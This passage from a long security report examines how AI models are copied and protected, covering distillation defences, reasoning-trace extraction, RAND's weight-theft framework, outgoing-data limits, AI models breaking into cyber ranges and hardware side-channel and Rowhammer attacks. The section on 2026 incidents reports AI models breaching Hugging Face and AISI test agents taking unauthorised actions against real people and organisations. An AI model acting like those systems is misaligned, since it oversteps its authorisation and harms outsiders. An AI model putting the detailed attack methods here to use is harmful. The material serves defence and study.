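Three more defences, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, check batches of 50 questions for signs of extraction. MMD and SEAT caught all 20 batches from QEDKS, whose questions follow templates, while PRADA caught none. Of the 20 batches from SeqKD, PRADA and SEAT caught one each and MMD caught none. PRADA also flagged one of the four honest batches. MMD and SEAT flagged none, but four batches are too few to show that their false alarms are rare. The low detection rate for SeqKD is more informative, because most of its questions had come from genuine users and a detector that sees only the questions cannot tell why someone is asking them.

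The three watermarks were unreliable. One, ADFP, left no trace in the SeqKD and SODA students. With QEDKS, the Radioactivity test returned a p-value of 0.000000025 for the student trained on watermarked answers and practically the same value for the student trained on answers without a watermark. Chance would produce such a strong signal about once in 40 million cases, so a provider that tested only the suspect model would have been certain of a watermark even if there was none.

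The fingerprinting method, DuFFin, did worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues compared each of three extracted students with each of four control models not extracted from the teacher. The student scored higher in only two of the twelve pairs, where guessing would average six. The highest-scoring model was a control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it is hardly unrelated to the teacher, since both come from the same company and generation.

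Two adaptive attacks were then used to try to remove the watermarks before training, one by paraphrasing the answers and the other by translating them into French and back. Radioactivity with SeqKD showed no evidence of a watermark even without these attacks, with a p-value of 0.31. Paraphrasing raised the p-value to 0.53 and translation raised it to 0.80, where a higher value means weaker evidence. The attacks had a clearer effect on the student's performance. Paraphrasing cut its accuracy from 58.1 to 56.1 per cent and its fidelity from 0.38 to 0.17, and translation cut them to 48.6 per cent and 0.09. A distiller who wants only accuracy could probably accept the loss from paraphrasing.

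### Whether hidden reasoning stays hidden

Providers have put most of their recent effort into protecting reasoning. In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reported the recovery of encrypted reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without breaking the encryption. Providers send the encrypted reasoning to customers to avoid storing it themselves. But they had not tied it firmly to the conversation, customer and model it came from, so it was only as safe as the least protected model that could read it. The researchers had no originals for comparison, but the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported.

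Hiding reasoning from customers can prevent leaks, but it can also cause them, because many developers had published records of their sessions without being able to read the encrypted parts. In 315,320 encrypted blocks from these records, the researchers found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys.

The three companies' fixes stopped the original attacks but were incomplete. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes another leak in a feature that shortens long conversations. OpenAI closed that leak on 23 October.

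According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI trains its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, to recognise extraction attempts and keep their reasoning private. Separate programs check what enters and leaves the models, including the data they pass to other software. The API also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older models with weaker protection can no longer read it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. This inconveniences honest developers whose programs tidy up long conversations, because the model loses its earlier reasoning.

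OpenAI used six models to test these protections with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. It reported the attacks' average success rate.

| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The effective improvement is 60-fold, rather than the 270-fold shown in the first row, because an attacker can choose the easier target. That target used to be earlier reasoning, where 54 per cent of attempts succeeded, and is now current reasoning, where 0.9 per cent do. If real attacks are about as good as the simulated ones, the 16,000 requests that OpenAI saw on two days in July would yield 8,640 pieces of reasoning at the old rate and 144 at the new one. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the leak in October showed that no test covers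 methods that nobody has thought of.

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence in actual use that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block extraction. The estimate can include only distillers whom Anthropic recognises, so it omits any who have learned to avoid detection.

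According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as the safeguards that keep Claude from helping to build bioweapons, and says it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. At that rate, Larchfield could still interrupt up to 86,000 honest requests a day.

### How much the hidden reasoning is worth

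Hiding a teacher model's reasoning would be a nearly complete defence against extraction if student models learned mainly from that reasoning. OpenAI tested whether they do by training copies of the same student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was given the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other was given what a customer sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of software tools.

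After fine-tuning on this material, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. According to OKDIARIO, after both students went through some reinforcement learning, the first stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other did better with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills. That conclusion is fair for an attacker with plenty of computing power, but the experiment also shows that a student can do well on visible output alone.

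Distillers may also be able to make up for some of the missing reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, March 2026) showed that a student model can benefit from plausible reasoning reconstructed from a teacher model's answers and summaries, even if it doesn't match the reasoning the teacher wrote. On a set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model trained on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries scored 52.4 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent for one trained on the answers and summaries themselves.

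The gap probably overstates what the student took from the teacher, because unsuitable training can make a model worse. In the same paper, a Qwen model's score on these problems fell from 71.2 to 61.0 per cent after training on answers alone. A more convincing comparison comes from a test of physics, chemistry and mathematics, in which a student trained on the reconstructed reasoning scored 31.6 per cent, while one trained on a weaker model's genuine reasoning scored 19.7 per cent.

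Withholding the summaries as well might make distillers' reconstructions only slightly less accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked their reconstructions against the public reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and the overlap in wording was about 53 out of 100 with summaries and 49 without. Withholding summaries would also take away honest customers' last view of the reasoning.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

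The American agencies advise providers to deceive distillers in return. Help Net Security reports that when providers suspect a campaign, the agencies recommend giving shorter reasoning, varying the style, and reaching correct information by different lines of reasoning. Without telling the users involved, providers can also move suspects to a less capable model and, once they have confirmed a campaign, change what the answers say.

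Secrecy makes good tactical sense because a blocked distiller knows at once that something is wrong, and the accused companies' software automatically switches to another route. A distiller who receives poor answers may not find out until after an expensive training run. Worse data can evidently deter a distiller, since Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable 5 because the model's safeguards spoiled the results.

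But secrecy also keeps people whom the provider suspects by mistake from complaining, which is their main protection. Suppose Larchfield moves 1,000 accounts to a weaker model and is right about 900. The other 100 customers pay full price for a worse service without knowing it. If Larchfield had blocked them instead, they would have complained within the hour and it could have corrected the mistake.

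Altered answers can also reach people who have no part in the campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so a false answer meant for Moonshot could end up in someone's accounts or medical notes. This is a strong argument against giving false answers, even when the provider has confirmed the distillation. It is a much weaker argument against giving correct answers with less reasoning, which are worse training data but do not mislead anyone.

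Researchers who test models may be given a different model from the one other customers get, and their results would then describe the wrong model. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. That helps those the provider knows about, but it cannot notify evaluators who test through ordinary accounts to see what the public sees. A provider could reduce this problem by stating in its terms that suspicious accounts may receive a different model, without saying which accounts or when.

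### Whether prevention is possible

Many of these results seem to support a general argument that defences can make extraction more expensive but never impossible. A useful answer contains something the customer did not have, and a model can learn from anything a person can learn from. Providers have to sell useful answers to strangers, so they also sell them material that can be used to train a model.

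When a student model is fine-tuned on a teacher's output, the loss for a token is zero only if the student was already certain of it, so every token it did not fully expect changes its weights. These changes make the student more likely to produce similar text, but they don't necessarily make it better at the task. Antidistillation sampling exploits this difference. In the researchers' own test, it lowered the student's score by 17 points while the teacher remained useful. Output can therefore be made somewhat less useful for training while staying useful to people, though nobody has shown a way to separate the two completely.

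The argument also does not apply to everything an extractor might want. A provider can in principle keep log-probabilities, the last layer's weights and the full reasoning secret, because an answer can be useful without them. It can even protect the behaviour itself by selling only to vetted customers or by not releasing the model. For a model on general sale, however, the argument seems right, and the practical question is how expensive the provider can make it to copy the model.

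Larchfield can deter some rivals without making copying impossible, by making it more expensive. Suppose a rival needs 10 million of Larchfield's answers at one cent each, for a total of $100,000. If Larchfield blocks 99 of every 100 attempts but charges for all of them, the same data costs $10 million. A rival that could produce equally good data on its own for $5 million would stop, while one that values the data at $50 million would carry on.

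Some companies still seem to find distillation worthwhile. In October, The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relayed a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that both companies had relied heavily on Astra's output for their newest models. Those models came out before OpenAI introduced the stronger protections of GPT-6.2. Even a 99 per cent reduction would leave 1.5 million of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, about 140 times the number of examples in the Shanghai data set.

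## Copying the weights by breaking into the servers

Hiding a model's reasoning and limiting each account help protect its answers, but they do not stop weight theft, which is the copying of the model's stored weights. The thief may find the weights in storage, in a forgotten backup or in the memory of a server that runs the model. In each case, the thief has to get past access control, the rules and programs that determine who may read what. An extractor instead uses the API, which the provider opened to sell answers.

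### What the thief has afterwards

A thief who copies Larchfield's terabyte of weights has all 500 billion exactly as the company trained them. The thief doesn't need to train a surrogate, and the stolen model gives practically the same probabilities for every next token as the original. The thief can also read the log-probabilities and full reasoning that Larchfield withholds from customers, because the model now runs on the thief's own machines. The stolen copy lacks the safeguards that run on Larchfield's servers, and further training can remove the model's own tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

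*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only the architecture and computing power as things a thief with the weights still needs. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost less than $5,000. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

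Extraction is easier to repeat than theft. A distiller can switch to a new model as soon as it comes out, as MiniMax did, whereas a thief has to break in again for every new version. Theft is harder for the provider to contain, because Larchfield can close a distiller's accounts halfway through a campaign but cannot recall a stolen file. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

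### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights. They fall into nine categories and range from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. RAND included a vector if there was evidence that attackers had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts reported non-public cases. RAND covers mimicry of a model as well as theft, so its list includes extraction and distillation, which this report does not count as weight theft.

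RAND then divided attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" by the money, skill, staff and existing access behind them. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class. A security level is the protection needed to stop attacks of the matching class, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds for weights |
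|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access control, access logs, encryption where practical |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a separate management system, monitoring of all copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, narrow interfaces, approval by several people |
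| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, isolated storage |
| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. A commercial model has to be online to serve customers, and RAND did not think existing products could defend any internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the measures of level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

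A company that meets level 3 may still have no defence against some vectors. RAND found eight vectors that were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attack but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. Extra spending on one category also doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, perfectly patched software doesn't prevent theft from a contractor who has an unprotected copy of the weights.

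In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind a model), with 44 vectors and five matching levels. A company first needs suitable protection for its weights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the insights behind them. It then adds measures for the insights. The two levels can differ, so a company that considers its weights the more likely target might choose level 4 for them and level 2 for its insights.

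A provider protects weights by gathering them in a few places, but it protects insights by dividing them up, so that few people or machines hold all of them. Stolen insights may also be useful for longer than stolen weights, because they help with the next model as well as the current one. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind needs eight times as much computing power as the leader, and stolen insights could remove much of that disadvantage.

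### Ways to reach the file

According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88 per cent of cyber incidents in the year to August 2026 began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. The figure covers incidents of every kind, not just attacks on AI companies, but Larchfield could be attacked in any of these four ways.

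The most exposed application is the software that serves the model, which has to read the weights to load them. If a flaw lets an outsider run code inside this software, that code can usually read whatever the software can, so the attacker doesn't need a password for the storage system. Suppliers fix known flaws with patches, but customers often install them late. RAND's examples include the breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords. It began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years. The attacker used the flaw to record the employee's typing and get a password to sensitive company material.

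Patching quickly does not help against flaws that the supplier has not yet discovered, known as zero-days. In an earlier study, RAND found that such a flaw typically remained unknown to outsiders for five years after an attacker's developers had found it. Two independent layers of defence may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but probably not one who has fifty.

Attackers can also enter through a dependency, which is outside software that the provider's programs use. If they add hostile code to a library before Larchfield installs it, Larchfield's own engineers bring that code into the company's systems. Attackers can also enter through a company that supplies services to the provider. The intruders who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into the company that maintained its heating and ventilation, then used that company's access to Target's network.

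Stolen credentials are the simplest route, since a valid password or access key makes the thief look like an employee. Some come from phishing or from insiders, but many are left unprotected. RAND cites a count of 5.5 unprotected secrets in every 1,000 changes that programmers submitted to GitHub, a website for sharing code. At that rate, 20,000 changes by Larchfield's engineers would expose 110 secrets. Most would not give access to the weights. A customer's API key, for instance, only gives free use of the model. A thief could also use an employee's credentials to make extraction easier, by resetting the counters that limit a customer's requests.

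#### Two incidents from 2026

In the incidents disclosed this year, the intruders were AI models. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports OpenAI's admission that several of its models, working together, had breached Hugging Face's systems and reached its production database. Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share models, so it is part of many AI companies' supply chain. An intruder with enough access to the site could read private weights or tamper with files that others download. ITPro does not report that the models did either.

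The second incident happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI reported that AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine cybersecurity test. In October the institute published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

Neither incident is known to have involved stolen weights. That is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the great majority of attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

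### Fewer copies, readers and commands

A provider first needs to know where its weights are. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because the other protections work only on copies the provider knows about. If Larchfield has three guarded copies and an engineer makes a fourth on a test server, the thief will look for the fourth because it is unguarded.

Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, so it works well against someone who copies a backup or steals a disk. But a server that runs the model has to decrypt the weights to use them, so someone who controls that server can copy the decrypted weights from memory or use the server's access to the key. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, is meant to prevent this.

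A narrow interface limits what even authorised staff can do. Most people who work with a model need to run it, test it or train it further, and none of these tasks requires a readable copy of the whole file. Larchfield could give its researchers a program with commands for those three tasks and no command for copying. An intruder with a researcher's password would get the same three commands and have to find a flaw in the program to do anything else. The program should be small enough for the security team to check thoroughly.

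If several people must approve a transfer of the weights, an attacker cannot copy them with one stolen password. Suppose 200 employees can each read Larchfield's weights alone, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of losing a password to an attacker. The chance that at least one of them loses a password is 18 per cent a year. With 20 such employees, it is 2 per cent. If any two of those 20 must approve a transfer together, the chance that an attacker gets the two passwords needed in the same year is about 0.02 per cent.

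The last figure is too optimistic because it assumes the losses are independent. A single phishing campaign could catch two members of the same team, and a flaw in the approval software could make both passwords unnecessary. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number was cut to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Narrow interfaces ease this dispute because they let many people use the weights without being able to copy them.

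### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are far larger than the text a model produces for customers, so the provider can limit the speed of outgoing data to get another chance to stop a thief who has got past every other defence. Copying Larchfield's terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, but about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. Customers would hardly notice the lower limit, because all their answers together come to about 4 megabytes a second.

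A thief could shorten the transfer by rounding each weight from two bytes to half a byte, which shrinks the file to 250 gigabytes but makes the model slightly worse. The last row of the table assumes customers are using 4 of the 10 megabytes a second.

| Rate available to the thief | Full file | Rounded copy | Share of the full file gone after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 4 minutes | All of it |
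| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes | 36% |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 6.9 hours | 3.6% |
| 6 megabytes a second | 46 hours | 11.6 hours | 2.2% |

If Larchfield's security team notices the transfer and cuts the connection within an hour, the limit of 10 megabytes a second means the thief gets at most 3.6 per cent of the weights, which is not a working model. Without the limit, the thief would have the whole file before anyone read the alert. The limit helps only if someone is monitoring transfers, and a thief can try to avoid notice by copying more slowly. At 100 kilobytes a second, the full file would take 116 days, by which time Larchfield might have replaced the model.

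The limit has to apply to the total data leaving through all the exits. If Larchfield had ten clusters, each allowed to send 10 megabytes a second, an intruder who controlled all of them could send a tenth of the file from each and finish in under three hours. An intruder who controls a server can also switch off a limit that runs as software on that machine, which is a reason to build the limit into separate hardware, as RAND's level 4 requires.

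RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. For a company that sells only text, the first group seems closer to the truth. Limits would interfere more with the work of a provider whose models produce video, because its ordinary traffic is much larger and could hide a stolen file. Even Larchfield would need an exception for sending a new model to a second data centre, and a thief could try to use that exception. The limits also do little to protect algorithmic insights, which may fit into a few lines of code.

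### AI models in a hardened network

A defender's time also depends on how fast an intruder can reach the file, and AI models have recently become much faster at this. AISI measures their progress in simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI, it finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

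On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it is more relevant to an AI developer than most tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The designers had not planted a way in, as they had in the April range.

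The models started with a connection to the network but no login. Their only instruction was to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research area's built-in administrator account, which would give them control of the area's Windows computers. The number of solved runs in the table comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
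|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer defences. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A Windows feature that guards stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the patches issued since September. Unlike most companies' networks,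 the range's network was also small and used no cloud services.

The test was harder in other ways because the models had no internet access or human help. AISI thinks they can probably do more than the test showed.

For Larchfield, the absence of security staff matters most. A 15-hour break-in followed by a 28-hour transfer would give a security team 43 hours to notice the attack. Zero Energy shows that a model can manage the break-in when nobody is watching. It did not test the transfer, because a scrambled password is tiny and the models did not have to send a large file out of the network.

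### What this means for estimates of attackers

RAND's five classes put money, skill and staff on a single scale. That was reasonable when attacking a hardened network required a team of experts that only rich organisations could afford. A run that costs $168 now provides the skill without a large budget or staff. The definitions of the security levels need not change, because RAND defines each class by what an operation can do and names groups such as criminal syndicates only as examples. But more people now belong in the higher classes, at least for attacks over a network. A provider that settled for level 2 because it expected only opportunists should probably reconsider.

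The change affects only some of RAND's nine categories. A cheap model can look for flaws in software, test stolen passwords and search for badly configured servers. It does not give its user physical access to a site, the money for a large bribe or the legal power to compel a supplier. State agencies therefore still have means that a small group with a good model lacks.

There are also limits to what the models can do over a network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested the model on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the highest category, "Elite". This was a large improvement on the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved between 14 and 17 per cent in the first three categories. Before Astra's release, OpenAI could not rule out that the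 model met its "Critical" threshold, for instance by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Low cost also makes repetition practical. RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds. If one $168 run had a 1 per cent chance of success against a real company, 100 independent runs would cost $16,800 and have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attacks on the same company are not independent, since it may notice the early ones, but an attacker willing to target any company can spread the runs across 100 companies.

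For now, OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring keep most attackers from using this capability. They would not restrain someone who had stolen the weights, and they do not apply to models that anyone can download. In July, AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025, according to AISI, but it warned that its result did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps in capability. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, does expect them to reach Astra's level during 2027.

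Haigh also cautions, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. His advice includes fixing flaws within hours instead of days, taking systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The last point would apply to RAND's 2024 feasibility scores, though not to its list of defences.

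## Attacks on the hardware that runs a model

A hardware attacker exploits the physical behaviour of the chips and memory, which the server's software does not fully control and often does not record. A thief who breaks into the server instead uses that software to copy the weights.

Some hardware attacks read information through a side channel, usually to copy a model. A side channel is information that leaks from a computation through timing, power use, radiation or memory traffic. Other attacks alter data or computations through fault injection, which means causing hardware errors on purpose, usually to spoil the model's answers or stop it. But several attacks published in 2026 alter memory in order to read it.

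### How a chip's behaviour reveals a model

A layer's size is the easiest thing for an attacker to find out, because a chip has to fetch the layer's weights from memory before using them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, or 34 megabytes at two bytes each. Doubling both dimensions raises that to 134 megabytes. A chip that reads a terabyte a second needs 34 microseconds for the smaller layer and 134 for the larger, so anyone who can time the layers or measure the memory traffic can tell them apart.

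Encrypting the memory does not hide this, since the chip still fetches the same amount of data at the same moments. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes research that recovered the architecture and parameters of encrypted models from memory traffic alone. It also describes attacks on shared processors, which leak information through the cache (a small, fast memory that several programs use), and on shared GPUs, which leak information through delays when the chip switches between customers' work.

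Individual weights are harder to read. They leak because a chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the number of bits that are 1, or that change, when it stores a number. Suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight of 3, 5 or 7. The table shows each product in binary and how many ones it contains.

| Input | If the weight is 3 | If the weight is 5 | If the weight is 7 |
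|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1001 (two) | 1111 (four) | 10101 (three) |
| 5 | 1111 (four) | 11001 (three) | 100011 (three) |
| 7 | 10101 (three) | 100011 (three) | 110001 (three) |

If the emissions are weak for the first input, strong for the second and medium for the third, the weight is 3. Real measurements are so noisy that an attacker needs thousands or millions of them. The attacker then picks the weight whose predicted emissions correlate best with them all.

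A neural network adds up many such products, which might seem to hide the single weights. However, a chip cannot add everything at once. It calculates a series of partial sums, each equal to the previous one plus the next product:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

An attacker who has found the first weight knows the first partial sum and can use it to find the second weight, and so on. If nine weights each have 35,000 plausible values, guessing all nine together means searching about 10⁴¹ combinations, while guessing them one after another takes 315,000 trials.

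### Two attacks on small devices

Most published attacks of this kind target edge devices, such as cameras and drones that run a model locally. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for such devices. They removed the cooling parts from a development board, held a probe over the chip and recorded its radio emissions while it ran a model.

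The researchers wanted to recover the architecture, meaning the type, size and other settings of every layer. A layer has 5,530 possible configurations. They ran candidate layers on the same hardware and looked for the one whose emissions matched the target's, then moved on to the next layer. This took about three hours per layer, so a 75-layer version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, would take a little over nine days.

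Across 18 published models, the attack recovered an average of 99.91 per cent of the settings, and it made no mistakes on 14 of them. In one model with 308 settings, its only error was to count 963 nodes in a layer that has 965. The attack does not recover weights. The average assumes that the attacker correctly guesses which earlier layers feed into a layer that combines several of them.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) targeted the weights of models running on two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which contain small GPUs. They assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture. Earlier physical attacks on GPUs had recovered only architectures.

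| | TPUXtract | BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA, Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Physical, with a probe near the chip | Physical, with a probe near the chip | Physical, with a probe near the chip |
| What it recovered | Settings of every layer | 9,564 parameters from two layers | 316 parameters from one layer |
| Recordings needed | One per candidate layer | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
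| Time | About 3 hours per layer | 10 days of recording, then 6 minutes per weight | 1 day of recording, then 5 minutes per weight |

The Orin Nano results cover only the first layer because the chip adds four products in a single step in later layers. An attacker then has to guess four 8-bit weights together, which gives 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Horvath and colleagues describe ways to reduce that number but do not show that these methods work in deep layers.

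The researchers had too little computing power to extract the whole model, though they think a well-funded company or state could do it. At six minutes per weight, a model with 5 million parameters would take one computer 57 years, or a thousand computers three weeks. At the same rate, Larchfield's 500 billion weights would take a million computers almost six years, even if someone could record the emissions of every chip involved.

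### Why limits on queries do not help

Both attacks aim to extract a model by attacking the hardware it runs on, so they belong to both categories. Under the perfect-safeguard test, TPUXtract counts as a hardware attack because it would work just as well if the model's answers revealed nothing. Kurian and colleagues point out that their attacker does not need to see the answers at all.

Defences against extraction through queries therefore do not stop these attacks. Withholding log-probabilities does not hinder an attacker who measures the hardware with a probe. A rate limit counts requests to the provider's API, and an attacker who owns the device sends none. On a shared server, an attacker can run a program alongside the model and observe it while it answers other customers, who all stay within their quotas.

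The maker of a camera or a car can seldom build in a low limit on how often the device runs its model, because the device must run it many times a second to do its job. Such a limit could slow down BarraCUDA, which needs up to 20 million runs. If the ten days of recording on the Jetson Nano produced all 20 million, the board ran the model about 23 times a second. With a limit of one run a second, the recording would take 231 days.

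### What one flipped bit does to a model

Rowhammer is the best-known way to alter a model through its hardware. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in tightly packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. With enough reads before the chip next refreshes those rows, a 0 can become a 1 or the reverse, even if the attacker has no permission to write to them.

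The damage depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format for weights has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*. Together they represent the number

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary, and the fraction is zero.

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.5005 |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
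| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

The last flip changes the exponent from 14 to 30, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. It has the same effect on any weight between about 0.00006 and 1, which covers nearly all the weights in a typical network. If a neuron adds up a thousand products of at most 0.5 each, their sum is at most 500, so a single product of 32,768 dominates the total. Later layers then receive a number far outside the range of their inputs during training.

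Large language models often use a different 16-bit format, BF16, which has eight exponent bits. The same flip in BF16 turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines the intermediate results that a server keeps in this format and reuses for later requests. Flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions caused a collapse less than 1 per cent of the time, so the dangerous positions are the top three exponent bits.

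Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to use Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. They found eight weak bits in the parts of the memory they tested. Their attack assumes that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same card, with its error correction off. The attacker cannot choose which weight ends up on a weak bit, so the researchers made 50 attempts per model and reported the worst result. The table shows how many images five classifiers labelled correctly before and after a single bit flip.

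| Model | Before (%) | After a flip in the top exponent bit (%) | After a flip in a fraction bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

The models choose among 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The exponent flip therefore left the models about as accurate as guessing, while the fraction flip made almost no difference. The table gives the worst of 50 attempts, but an attacker would need fewer, because the average model had lost over 99 per cent of its accuracy after eight.

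An owner would soon notice a model whose answers are no better than guesses. Reloading the weights from storage would repair it, because the bit flip affects only the copy in the graphics card's memory.

### Error correction and the attacks of 2026

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. The version on these Nvidia cards appears to use one check byte for every 16 bytes. It can correct one wrong bit in each 16-byte group and detect two, but three can make it change the data to another wrong value. GPUHammer produced only single flips, so ECC would have stopped it. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Nvidia responded in 2025 by advising customers to turn ECC on. Turning it on slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent and used about 6.5 per cent of the memory. If Larchfield's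 cards slowed down as much, it would lose between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens a second.

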